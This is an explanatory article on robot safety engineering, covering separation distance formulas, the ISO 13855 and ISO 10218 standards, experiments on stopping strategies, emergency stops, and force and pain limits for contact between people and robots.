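Two members of the NIST team, Jeremy Marvel and Richard Norcross, later described a remaining problem with the published formula, in a paper cited by *Time to Contact for Robot Safety Stop in Close Collaborative Tasks* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and Alenyà, 2023). The formula leaves much of the implementation to the integrator, the company that installs the robot. There is no standard way to measure the two speeds or calculate the times, and the margins for error are hard to set. Two integrators could therefore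 apply the same formula to the same robot and get different distances.

### What the sensors can miss

The terms Zd and Zr account for errors of a few centimetres in the measured position of a person or robot, but no realistic margin could account for a person whom the sensors fail to detect.

In the NIST system, a person standing between a scanner and someone else could hide the second person's approach. The team wrote software to identify these blind areas but had not yet connected it to the part that stopped the robot. The tracker also ignored places where fixed objects stood when the team set it up. If someone later moved a conveyor, a person could walk undetected through the space where it had been until an operator recorded the background again.

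Slow updates add a smaller error. A camera system that measures positions 20 times a second leaves 50 milliseconds between measurements, during which a walking person moves 8 cm and a robot at 2 m/s moves 10 cm. The designer has to include this delay in the reaction time so that the required distance covers both movements.

People can also move faster than the formula assumes. The current edition of ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024) describes its approach speeds as proven in practice but excludes running, jumping and falling. In the worked example, someone running at 3 m/s toward an arm moving at 1 m/s would close the 0.89 m gap in about 0.23 seconds, when the arm would still be moving at almost 0.6 m/s. Designing for that runner would require a gap of 1.45 m, and the arm would then stop for many people who were only walking past.

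### Slowing down before stopping

A robot that slows as somebody approaches needs less distance by the time they are close. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement with a laser scanner and two nested zones. Outside the larger warning zone, a person has no effect on the robot. Between the edge of the warning zone, at distance d1, and that of the protective zone, at d0, the robot's speed falls in a straight line:

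speed = normal speed × (d − d0) ÷ (d1 − d0)

where d is the distance between them. Halfway between the two edges, the robot runs at half speed. Once the person enters the protective zone, it stops and stays under monitoring.

A linear ramp between speed and distance is reasonable because the required distance includes a squared speed term, so it curves upward as speed rises. If the zones leave enough room at standstill and at normal speed, they therefore also leave enough at every speed in between. In the worked example, the ramp runs from 0.16 m at standstill to 1.92 m at 2 m/s. When the robot is moving at 1 m/s, the person is 1.04 m away and the required distance is only 0.89 m.

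### The Udine comparison

If the controller always assumes the robot's slowest possible stop, much of the distance it keeps is unnecessary, because an arm that is moving slowly with its load close to the base can stop much sooner. Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, measured how much working time a more precise estimate could save.

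At the University of Udine in Italy, 27 volunteers aged 22 to 40 walked along tape on the floor beside a seven-joint Franka Emika arm. The arm moved between four points in a 10-second cycle, which it completed three times. A depth camera tracked the volunteers' bodies, and the controller surrounded each part of the arm with a safety zone as wide as the protective distance. The arm stopped when a person's body met a zone. The volunteers kept walking at a steady pace without reacting to the robot.

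The researchers compared three ways of setting the zones:

- Static zones assumed the longest stopping time at every moment.
- A linear search went through a list of stopping times, from short to long, and chose the first that the arm could manage without exceeding its mechanical limits.
- Optimal scaling calculated the shortest achievable stop from the arm's current position, speed and acceleration, within limits on joint torque and on how abruptly the motion could change. It also counted only the part of the arm's braking movement that was directed along the line to the person.

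All three methods used an assumed approach speed of 1.6 m/s for the person, whatever the person's actual speed, so the gain came from better knowledge of the robot.

With optimal scaling, the arm finished its task in 60.7% less time than with static zones and made 63.7% fewer stops. The average stopping time was 57.5% shorter. With static zones, the arm never moved while a person was inside its workspace.

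The results for the linear search are less clear. The introduction and conclusion give it a 53.0% time saving over static zones, but the results section gives it only 16.5% and reports 53.0% as the saving of optimal scaling over the linear search. The introduction is probably right, because the results section also reports that the linear search cut the arm's idle share by two thirds compared with static zones, which would be hard to reconcile with so small a saving. The 16.5% would then be optimal scaling's advantage over the linear search, close to its 17.3% advantage in another test, where the volunteers walked around the table.

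These savings depend on where and how often people walk near the robot. The volunteers repeatedly walked into its workspace, which is the worst case for static zones. A robot that people approach once an hour would gain little. Scalera and colleagues expect a larger benefit with heavier arms, whose stopping times depend more on how they are moving.

### Stopping by time instead of distance

The two previous reductions come from the robot's terms in the formula. Another approach uses where the person is actually going. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues trigger a stop when the time to contact (another name for the available time) falls to the time the robot needs to stop.

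The method treats the robot's gripper and the person's hand as spheres. It assumes that both keep their current speed and direction, and solves an equation for when the spheres would touch. If the equation has no solution in the future, the method predicts no collision and the robot carries on.

The two rules differ most when the hand and the robot move in the same direction. Suppose a hand moving at 0.3 m/s follows a gripper moving at 0.2 m/s, and the robot needs half a second to stop. The simplified distance rule in the comparison adds the two speeds and stops the robot when the gap is 25 cm. But the gap is closing at only 0.1 m/s, so contact is 2.5 seconds away. The time-based rule stops the robot when the gap is 5 cm.

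In simulations with 1,000 hand speeds for each situation, the robot moved for about nine times as long before stopping when a faster hand followed it, and about twice as long when the robot followed a slower hand. When the hand and robot approached each other, the two rules gave nearly the same result. The robot never hit the hand, but when one followed the other, the robot ended up about half as far away. Runs with a real arm and a simulated person showed the same pattern.

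Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude that the method greatly improves productivity while slightly compromising safety, because working time rose by a larger percentage than the distance fell. This comparison is weak because a distance can fall by at most 100%, while working time can rise by any percentage. The distance rule they tested may also be stricter than ISO's formula, which they describe as using the speeds at which the person and robot move toward each other.

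A more serious problem is that people change their minds. Suppose the gripper follows a hand at 0.2 m/s while the hand moves away at 0.1 m/s. With a gap of 6 cm, the time-based rule lets the robot continue. If the hand then stops, the robot could travel up to 10 cm before stopping, and would touch the hand. The distance rule would have stopped the robot at a gap of 15 cm, before it could make contact. At 0.2 m/s a touch may be harmless, depending on the contact limits for that part of the body. The experiments did not test higher speeds, where the same mistake would matter more.

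Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, address the assumption that a person moves at constant speed. A control barrier function is a mathematical rule that changes a robot's commands whenever they would push some quantity past a safe limit. Here the quantity is the smallest predicted gap between person and robot during a worst-case stop, and the prediction includes the person's acceleration. They tested two versions in simulation and on a UR10e arm. The better one mainly adjusted the robot's speed, and its mean deviation from the planned path was 63% lower than that of the other version, which dodged more. Acceleration gives earlier warning that someone is speeding up or slowing down, but it cannot reveal a movement they have not yet begun.

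### Large margins, frequent stops and defeated safeguards

Each of these methods is meant to recover working time lost to large margins. A large margin protects people from tracking errors and sudden movements, but it also stops the robot for people who were never in danger. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes the usual alternative: running the robot at one constant speed, slow enough for the worst possible collision at that workplace. The robot then stops less often but takes longer to complete every cycle, even when nobody is near.

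Lost output can lead people to weaken the protection. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* argues that most improvements in operator safety have made these systems less efficient, and that lower efficiency makes people less willing to accept them. A supervisor with a production target to meet may ask a technician to shrink the protective zone, and a worker may learn which route past the robot the scanner does not cover. Helander and colleagues described the same pressure to keep the line moving, but in their case it affected an operator's decision to press a button rather than the settings of a sensor. The evidence that lost output weakens protection is indirect, because none of these experiments gave anyone a reason to get around the protection.

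If people are under pressure to bypass safeguards, a smaller margin can be safer than a larger one, because a 1.5 m zone that stays switched on protects people better than a 3 m zone that somebody disables after a week. ISO requires designers to consider whether people could reach over, under, around or through a safeguard, which helps prevent shortcuts but does not reduce the motive for taking them.

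Better information about where people go can reduce the motive. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes mapping people's positions with a camera and using the map to suggest new zones. Designers can then compare the cost, cycle time and floor space of the old and new layouts. Moving a walkway half a metre might prevent more needless stops than a better algorithm would. But past positions are a poor guide to the rare visitor who walks somewhere unusual, so the protective distance still has to come from the formula.

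### The current standards

ISO replaced the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 in November 2024. According to Pilz, the general formula is now:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

K is the approach speed, still 1.6 or 2 m/s, and T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. If designers measure T, they use the highest of ten measurements. DDS is the reaching distance, which corresponds to C in the older formula, and Z adds an allowance for other factors, such as measurement errors and weakening brakes.

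The new edition also adds a term for a hazard that itself moves after the sensor has detected someone:

SM = v₀ × T − (d ÷ 2) × tm² + (a ÷ 2) × ts²

Here v₀ is the machine's starting speed, d its deceleration and tm its braking time. The last part applies when the machine is still accelerating at rate a during the control system's response time ts. For the arm in the worked example, moving at a steady 1 m/s, SM is 0.25 m, which equals Sr plus Ss, so the two standards agree in this case.

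ISO now also defines speed and separation control, in which a machine may change its path as well as its speed to keep the required distance. If ISO 13855 differs from the standard for a particular kind of machine, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, the more specific standard takes precedence.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 was its first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). It absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that speed and separation monitoring now has its own clause in Part 2, which covers finished installations. The distance formulas are in a normative annex, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow. The procedure for measuring contact forces moved to an annex that is only informative.

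The new edition also links speed and separation monitoring more explicitly to functional safety, which means ensuring that a protective system still works when one of its components fails. Even a correct formula offers no protection if the scanner that measures the distance has failed unnoticed. The NIST system would not have met such a requirement, and its designers said it was unsuitable for real use.

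ANSI's preview of Part 1, the part for robot makers, lists safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance. If one of these functions limits the stopping distance to, say, 20 cm, the integrator can use that figure instead of the worst result from the manufacturer's graphs. A compulsory annex specifies how to measure stopping times and distances.

ISO excludes from Part 2 the hazards of mobility when a robot arm rides on a driverless truck or mobile platform. If an arm tip moves toward a person at 1 m/s on a cart travelling the same way at 1 m/s, it approaches the person at 2 m/s, and the protective distance has to include the stopping distances of both the arm and the cart. Ding and colleagues' humanoid could also walk toward the light curtain, so they restricted its route and speed. They presented their protective distance as a worst-case estimate, not a certified value,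 because the stopping time depended on the robot's balance and where it was in its stride.

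## How does freedom of movement make a robot harder to predict and confine?

A designer has to know both the protective distance, which is the gap a robot needs to stop in time, and where the robot could be. A carriage on a rail can approach from only two directions, but an arm on a cart can approach from almost any direction, so people have more places to watch and guards have to cover more space.

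### Joints, a travelling base and a free choice of path

Freedom of movement can mean extra joints, a mobile base, or software that picks the path while the robot is operating, and each causes a different problem.

Extra joints let a robot arm take more postures, which makes it harder to predict because its elbow may swing out while its hand barely moves. If the arm's base is bolted to the floor, a fence just beyond its full reach confines it however many joints it has. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues suggest in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety* that an arm with more than six joints may be hard to predict even when its hand moves in a straight line. They did not test this, since their arm had six.

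When a robot's base moves, the area its arm can reach moves with it. The tracked rescue robot described in *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) drives at up to 1.5 m/s and has an arm with a reach of 1.54 m. With the base still, the arm could cover a circle of about 7.5 m². After two seconds of driving at top speed, the centre of that circle could be three metres away. A fence would have to enclose everywhere the robot may drive, which is often where people work, so safety sensors usually have to be mounted on the robot.

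When software picks the path, the robot's reach and top speed stay the same, so a fence that worked before still works. But people can no longer learn the robot's routine, and any guard inside the fence has to allow for everywhere the robot could go, not just where one program sends it. Designers can recover some of this space by limiting the robot's joints or its permitted area. Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* has clauses on limiting motion and setting up such restricted spaces.

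Neither the standards for robot arms nor those for mobile bases fully cover a robot that combines the two. Bostelman and Marvel note in *Control Fusion for Safe Multi-robot Coordination* that the two sets of standards overlap little. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* is still a working draft, and it excludes robots that must balance actively.

### How far a robot could get in half a second

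The reachable region is everywhere that any part of the robot could be within a given time. Treating the robot as a point that can move at its top speed v in any direction open to it gives a simple upper bound on this region. In time t, the point gets no further than vt from where it started. It could be anywhere along a length of 2vt on a rail, in a circle of radius vt on a floor, or in a sphere of radius vt if it can move in three dimensions.

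| Where the point can move | Size of the region | At 1 m/s for 0.5 s | At 2 m/s for 0.5 s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along a rail | 2vt | 1 m | 2 m | 2 times |
| Across a floor | πv²t² | 0.79 m² | 3.1 m² | 4 times |
| Through space | (4/3)πv³t³ | 0.52 m³ | 4.2 m³ | 8 times |

The more directions a robot can move in, therefore, the more each increase in speed adds to the space it can reach. Time matters as much as speed because the formulas depend only on the product of the two. In the 1.42 seconds that the Japanese guidance allowed for a slow reaction, a robot moving at 1 m/s could reach any point in 6.3 m² of floor, eight times the area it could reach in half a second.

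The exponent can't exceed three, because the hand moves in three-dimensional space however many joints the arm has. But extra joints can raise v. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues show in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) that the turning speeds of an arm's joints can add up from the base to the tip. If a 90 cm arm has a single joint at its base, turning at one radian (about 57 degrees) per second, its tip moves at 0.9 m/s. If the arm instead has three 30 cm links, each with a joint at its base turning at that speed in the same direction, the outstretched tip moves at 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 m/s.

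The bound is too large in some ways, because it ignores inertia. Suppose a point is moving at 1 m/s and its motors can change its velocity by at most 3.33 m/s², the braking rate in the earlier worked example. After half a second, the point must be within 42 cm of a spot half a metre ahead of where it started, so it can't have reached somebody directly behind its starting position. Joint limits and the ends of rails also rule out some places that the bound includes.

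In another respect, the bound is too small, because it covers only a single point on the robot. A robot gripping a one-metre board by the middle can hit someone half a metre from its hand. The region has to include the elbow, the tool and the load.

### Checking each movement together with a stop

The bound describes what an onlooker knows, and an onlooker can't tell which movement comes next. The robot's own controller has the plan, so it can work out a much smaller region. Pereira and colleagues built a controller that uses this advantage. It repeats the following check every 2 milliseconds:

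1. Take the next small step of the planned movement and add a complete stop to the end of it.
2. Calculate the space that every link of the arm will sweep through until the arm is at rest.
3. Calculate everywhere the person could be by then, if any part of the body can move at 2 m/s in any direction.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, carry out the step. If they do, carry out the stop that passed the check in the previous cycle.

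The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if it has already checked a stop to follow it, so it always has a safe stop available. This guarantee holds only if the sensors locate everybody, nobody moves faster than 2 m/s and the arm brakes as the model predicts. A person can still walk into a stopped arm.

Extra joints add much less difficulty for this controller than for an onlooker. The calculation grows only in proportion to the number of joints, and the region stays narrow because the controller has the path. It doesn't need the whole path in advance, and Thumm and colleagues use the same kind of check on arms whose path changes during operation.

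Most of the uncertainty comes from the person. In the 0.186 seconds that Pereira and colleagues allowed for sensing and stopping, a hand could move 37 cm in any direction. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) predicts people's movements from camera images to shrink the region where a person might be. The median region was 0.09 m³, compared with 0.69 m³ for the worst-case model. But the smaller regions missed the true position of a body joint in 1.6 of 10,000 cases, about 30 times as often as the worst-case model.

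Few of these misses would lead to a collision, because the robot also has to be in the wrong place at the time. Using simulations, the team estimated at most about one dangerous failure per million hours if a person is in the robot's way for 2.3 minutes of each hour. In trials with a real robot arm, the arm always stopped before the person could reach it. But the system assumes that exactly one person is present, and it has no backup hardware, so it could not pass certification on its own.

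Ruling out all contact also reduces working time. In the 2024 tests, a person worked within reach of a real arm. The arm kept 55.9% of its performance without protection when the controller stopped it before any contact, and 93.7% when the controller allowed contact below set energy limits.

The team left humanoids and arms on mobile bases to future work. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) observes that safety methods for arms often depend on features of the particular machine, such as its chain of links and the way it brakes. A safety proof for an arm may therefore not apply to a robot with legs. The proof assumes that stopping is safe, but *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid cannot simply cut its power.

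### Jigsaw puzzles beside a moving arm

Pereira and colleagues also tested how 28 people aged 22 to 30, with little or no experience of robots, worked with such a controller. Each person had to assemble a children's jigsaw at a table, fetching the pieces one at a time from the base of a moving robot arm. The arm moved at random between three positions at up to 0.43 m/s.

For 15 of the people, the arm ran with the verified controller. For the other 13, it stopped whenever they entered a fixed zone that extended 37 cm beyond its workspace. Everyone did the puzzle 12 times over three days.

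The arm lost a median of 36.2 seconds per puzzle with the verified controller, 36% less than the 56.6 seconds it lost with the fixed zone. People's finishing times did not differ significantly between the two. One person said that when the arm moved to one side, they tried to take pieces from the other side. This tactic helps only with the verified controller, because the fixed zone stops the arm wherever the person stands inside it.

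After one puzzle, the two groups felt about equally safe. After 12, the people with the fixed zone felt safer, even though both methods guaranteed that the arm would stop before contact. Six of the 15 people with the verified controller said they needed more time to adapt to the robot, compared with one of the 13 people with the fixed zone. The fixed zone stopped the arm earlier and further away, which may explain the difference.

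The arm always kept to its planned path and changed only its speed, which Pereira and colleagues thought might make it more predictable. Some people still misunderstood it. One thought it was adapting to them over time, and another thought it sped up after a stop to make up for lost time. An arm that also changed its route could be harder to understand, but the experiment did not cover that.

### Stop buttons on robots that drive away

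A worker can learn where the stop button on a fixed cell is, but a button on a mobile robot moves with the robot. If Athena drove away at its top speed of 1.5 m/s, someone two metres behind it and walking at 1.6 m/s would need 20 seconds to reach it. If it drove toward them, it would already be close enough to hit them by the time they could reach the button.

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes an alternative in which the motors ran only while an operator held down a button on a remote control. Letting go stopped the robot, as with the enabling switch on a teach pendant.

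Other mobile robots have a wireless emergency stop. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest for disaster-response robots, required one on every entry. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes an entrant that also had an emergency stop button on its base.

A radio command may not arrive, however. In early tests for *Field Notes*, a robot went out of range just before it would have received the stop command, and its motor controller kept carrying out its last command. The usual protection is a watchdog, a timer that stops the motors when messages stop arriving. If the timer waits 0.3 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 45 cm before it begins to stop.

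Large sites need several radio cells, and a portable stop switch must change cells as its user walks around. Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, measured how long these changes take in a test setup with cables and adjustable signal strength, not in a real factory. Even with a weak signal, 99% of the changes took less than a second, though a few with a moderate signal took up to about 2.6 seconds.

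While the switch is changing from one cell to the other, it is connected to neither. If robots stop as soon as they lose contact with it, they will stop whenever somebody carries it across a boundary. If they wait a second before stopping, a robot moving at 1 m/s covers a metre while the switch does nothing. Beuster and colleagues suggest putting two radios in the switch for demanding uses, so that the connection never breaks.

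Two stop buttons for the same robot may also do different things. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a robot whose wireless stop button makes the arms hold their position and cuts power to the wheels, so a person can push the robot away. The button on the robot itself cuts all battery power, including to its sensors and computer.

### Which robots does one button stop?

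When several robots share an area, a person also has to know which of them a button stops. Engineers call this the button's span of control, and ISO covers it in a separate clause for emergency stops.

*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop where dancers moved beside robot arms while other people stood by with red stop buttons. When one arm came close to a dancer's thigh, the person holding its button stopped it. A second arm opposite kept moving with another dancer, which was reasonable because that dancer was in no danger. In a warehouse aisle, somebody could press the wrong button and still have a robot coming toward them.

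At the other extreme, Hoist Magazine reports on a commercial system in which one radio signal stops an unlimited number of mobile robots. The operator doesn't have to find the right button, but a needless stop causes a much larger loss. In Helander and colleagues' formula, the threshold for pressing rises in proportion to that loss. If stopping 20 robots needlessly causes 20 times the loss of stopping one, the operator should wait for evidence 20 times as strong. People can hesitate to stop even a single robot. The woman who stopped the arm at the workshop said she had worried about interrupting the dancer and wasn't sure she had pressed the button properly.

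Closely supervising several robots takes many people. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* describes early tests of Proteus, a low robot that carries carts in Amazon's warehouses. Up to six robots ran at once, and each had two chaperones nearby to stop it if it did something unexpected. This much supervision would be hard to sustain in daily work.

### Can people tell where a robot is going?

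Researchers distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets someone who doesn't know the goal infer it. The two can conflict when, for example, a robot is heading for the left-hand of two aisles. Going straight there is predictable, but moving left earlier than necessary would be more legible.

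Fraune and Knepper combined five small studies at Amazon, including a focus group with 24 workers and a session in which 20 workers and managers acted out encounters with robots. Workers wanted robots to move in straight lines without jerking or reversing suddenly. They also wanted to know each robot's destination, and one proposed a sign on its back with the number of the drop-off point. They preferred explicit signals such as blinkers, and nobody asked for legible motion. However, some people in one study did not realise that a robot's light strips were turn signals.

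People also drew conclusions that a robot's movement did not support. One worker saw a robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason and took this as a sign that it could stop for a person, without knowing whether it could detect people. The robots' safety systems also made their movement harder to interpret, because they sometimes registered floor reflections as objects and slowed or stopped the robots.

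The focus group wanted robots to stay 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 m) away, especially when moving quickly, and to travel at no more than about 1.3 m/s. If such a robot and a person walking at 1.6 m/s approach each other head-on from that distance, they meet in 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. A slow reaction takes 1.42 seconds, which would leave little or no time to act, even if the distance feels comfortable.

In NIOSH's virtual-reality experiment with mobile robots, the effect of a robot's route on people's surprise depended on its speed. *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* reports that at 1.5 m/s, average surprise was 1.28 on a six-point scale when the route was straight and 1.72 when it curved around a shelf. At 0.5 and 1 m/s, the route made no significant difference. The researchers think people could see the robot better on the straight route, so the curve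 itself may not have caused the extra surprise. They did not test several robots at once, and they write that the effect of having more than one is unknown.

These studies measured comfort, preferences or how quickly people finish a task, not whether a blinker or a straight path helps someone press stop or step aside sooner. The pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues timed people's responses, but its arm only moved back and forth along one line. So none of these experiments shows whether people take longer to recognise a wrong movement when a robot has more possible correct movements.

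### Steering around a person

Freedom of movement can also reduce the need to stop a robot. A carriage on a rail can only slow down, stop or reverse when somebody stands in its way, while a robot that can steer may go around them. The workers in Fraune and Knepper's focus group suggested that a robot should pull over, or take another route if the way ahead was too narrow.

An arm with a spare joint can also move its other parts while the hand holds its pose. Six joints are enough to place the hand, so an arm with seven usually has one degree of freedom left over. Fabian and colleagues gave Athena's arm seven joints for this reason.

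Suppose a robot's upper arm and forearm are each 40 cm long, and its wrist is 60 cm from its shoulder. If the shoulder and wrist can turn freely, the elbow can swing around a circle with a radius of about 26 cm. To avoid a person, the elbow could move up to 53 cm while the hand kept holding a part in place. The circle shrinks to a point as the arm straightens.

This doesn't help when the person is standing where the hand has to go. The elbow may also swing toward somebody else, and a worker watching the hand would get no warning. A controller could check that the arm can stop safely during each detour, as it does for any other movement, which would protect both people if the sensors detect them. But the arm in the jigsaw experiment never left its path, and Fabian and colleagues did not test Athena's spare joint around people, so neither study shows how many stops such detours would avoid.

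## When is a robot slow and light enough that a late stop does no harm?

Stopping a robot and steering it around someone both take time, and at close quarters there may be no time for either. A person and a robot arm taking parts from the same tray are often a few centimetres apart, and an arm that kept the protective distance would hardly ever move. In power and force limiting, the designer assumes that nobody will intervene in time, accepts that the robot may touch someone, and keeps its speed, mass and force low enough that the contact stays within set limits for the human body.

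### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit from this model in four steps:

1. A robot of mass m_R hits a resting body part of mass m_H at speed v. The flesh compresses like a spring until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force peaks.
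2. Momentum is conserved, so by that moment the two masses have lost ½ × μ × v² of kinetic energy, where μ = (m_R × m_H) ÷ (m_R + m_H).
3. The spring has taken up this energy. A spring of stiffness k that presses with force F stores F² ÷ (2k).
4. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

- F is the force that the standard permits on that part of the body.
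- k is the stiffness of the body part, or how much force it takes to compress it by a given distance.
- μ is the reduced mass of person and robot, which is always less than the lighter of the two.
- m_H is the mass that resists the blow. The standard uses 0.6 kg for a hand but a whole body's 75 kg for a thigh, because a standing person can't pull the leg away.
- m_R is the robot's effective mass, which the standard estimates as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload.

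*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the standard's values for the chest as a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The standard doubles the force limit to 280 N for brief impacts. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass μ is 8 kg and the permitted speed is 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s. At that speed, the chest would compress by 11 mm. If the robot's effective mass is 50 kg, μ rises to 22 kg and the permitted speed falls to about 0.38 m/s.

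A small contact area can lower the speed limit further, because the standard also restricts pressure. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the example of a chest contact over one square centimetre with an arm whose moving parts weigh 23.9 kg. The pressure limit permits only 240 N there, so the arm may move at up to 0.50 m/s, compared with 0.58 m/s under the force limit.

The speed in the formula is the closing speed, and a designer can limit only the robot's contribution to it. Someone who walks into a motionless robot at 1.6 m/s exceeds the limit, just as they would by walking into a post.

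### Clamping against a fixed object

The formula assumes that the person can recoil, which ISO calls transient contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp part of the body against something else, such as a table or another part of the robot, and the force limit for the chest is lower, at 140 N.

Zanella and colleagues argue that lowering the force limit is not enough to account for clamping. A clamped body part cannot move away, so it has to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy, and the robot's full mass should therefore replace μ in the formula. The standard keeps μ, which permits a 50 kg robot to move at 0.19 m/s against a clamped chest. Using the full mass lowers the limit to 0.13 m/s. The table uses this stricter formula for clamping.

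| Effective robot mass | Free impact on the chest (280 N) | Clamped chest (140 N) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 0.84 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 10 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 50 kg | 0.38 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| 200 kg | 0.31 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| 1,000 kg | 0.29 m/s | 0.03 m/s |

These figures also suggest that contact at 250 mm/s may not always be harmless. Thumm and colleagues report that the final draft of the 2025 standard treats any contact below that speed as safe in reduced-speed mode. By the stricter formula, however, a robot moving at 250 mm/s would exceed the limit for a clamped chest if its effective mass were above about 12.5 kg.

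A clamped person also has to be able to get free. If the arm stops and its brakes lock, it may keep pressing until it backs away or somebody pushes it off. The pain limits give little indication of how long a person can bear this. In the pinching tests in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the volunteers held a switch that made the rod spring back as soon as they felt slight pain. A trapped worker has such a switch only if the designer provides one.

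### What collision detection can and cannot stop

Many robot arms detect contact from the torque at their joints. The controller measures this torque directly or estimates it from the motor current, then compares it with the torque the planned movement should need. It treats a large difference as a collision and stops the arm or moves it away.

Braking after contact usually comes too late to reduce the first peak in force. In the spring model, the force on the chest peaks 28 milliseconds after a 10 kg robot makes contact. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) struck volunteers on the shoulder muscle and thigh with a 13 kg pendulum, and the force peaked after 28 to 41 milliseconds on average. The arm in the NIST tests took 113 milliseconds to begin braking, so only a low speed before contact can limit the first peak.

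Collision detection is more useful after the initial impact, when the motors may keep pushing. The formula leaves out this push and counts only the energy that the robot brings into the collision. If the motors kept an arm moving at 0.1 m/s against a clamped chest, the force would rise by 250 N every tenth of a second. Even at this low speed, an arm that reacted as slowly as NIST's would reach about 280 N, twice the clamping limit, before it began to brake.

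The sensitivity of a torque-triggered stop depends on where the contact occurs, because torque is force multiplied by distance from the joint. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, a KUKA arm stopped when the external torque at any joint exceeded 20 Nm. Reaching that threshold takes a sideways push of 20 N one metre from a joint, but 200 N ten centimetres from it. Joints further out than the contact register nothing. When volunteers pushed the upper part of an arm in *Research on Robot Collision Response Based on Human–Robot Collaboration*, only the first two joints registered the push.

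In addition to using detection, the researchers with the KUKA arm measured contact force and pressure ten times at each of five speeds, and used the results to set a maximum robot speed for each part of the body. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* (2021), a protocol from an EU-funded robot safety project, also checks clamping by measurement.

### Heads and sharp tools

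A speed that is acceptable for the chest can be far too high for the face, and a worker who bends down to pick up a screw may put their face where their chest was. The standard doubles the force limits for impacts on most of the body, but not on the face, skull or forehead. *Safe physical HRI* interprets ISO/TS 15066 more strictly, as forbidding any contact with the head while the robot is still moving.

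The limits for the neck are less certain. Behrens and colleagues tested the bone at the base of the neck, but the physicians advising them ruled out tests on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it. The team instead estimated limits for the muscle from measurements on the temple.

Sharp objects cause a different kind of injury from the one in the spring model, because they concentrate energy on a small area and can cut the skin. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, swung metal edges, wedges and thin sheets at pigs' feet, which stood in for human hands, in 1,080 glancing collisions. A bare edge broke the skin at energies as low as about 0.8 joules, close to the lowest they tested, so the true threshold may be lower. Head-on blows broke the skin at less than half the energy of glancing ones.

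A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg has 0.8 joules of kinetic energy at 0.4 m/s. With the standard's values for the back of the hand (280 N and 75 N/mm), the formula gives a speed limit of about 1.4 m/s for blunt contact. A robot could therefore be well within that limit and still cut someone with a sharp part it is carrying.

Collision detection may not help either, since a blade needs little force to cut. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* recounts German Aerospace Center experiments in which a lightweight arm without collision detection drove sharp tools deep into soft tissue. Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked a safety conference in 2016 whether a "wimpy" robot that handles a knife is acceptable, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. Whether such a robot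 is acceptable depends on the knife, even if the arm is weak.

Robot hands add hazards because their fingers can pinch. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found no standard that covers pinching and crushing by hands with several fingers.

### How good are the limits?

The standard's pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small metal block against 29 places on the bodies of 100 adults until it began to hurt. Most of the force limits come from older literature and were considered preliminary when the standard was written.

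Behrens and colleagues set out to replace them with measurements on 112 volunteers. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones that played nature sounds, so that they would not tense up, while a pendulum struck them a little faster each time until they reported pain. Han and colleagues ran a similar test on 37 young men. Both teams found lower impact limits than the standard's:

| Place on the body | ISO/TS 15066 | Behrens and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
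|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | about 110 N | not tested |
| Shoulder muscle | 300 N | 115 N | 168 N (wedge), 272 N (cylinder) |
| Thigh | 440 N | 204 N | 255 N (wedge), 311 N (cylinder) |

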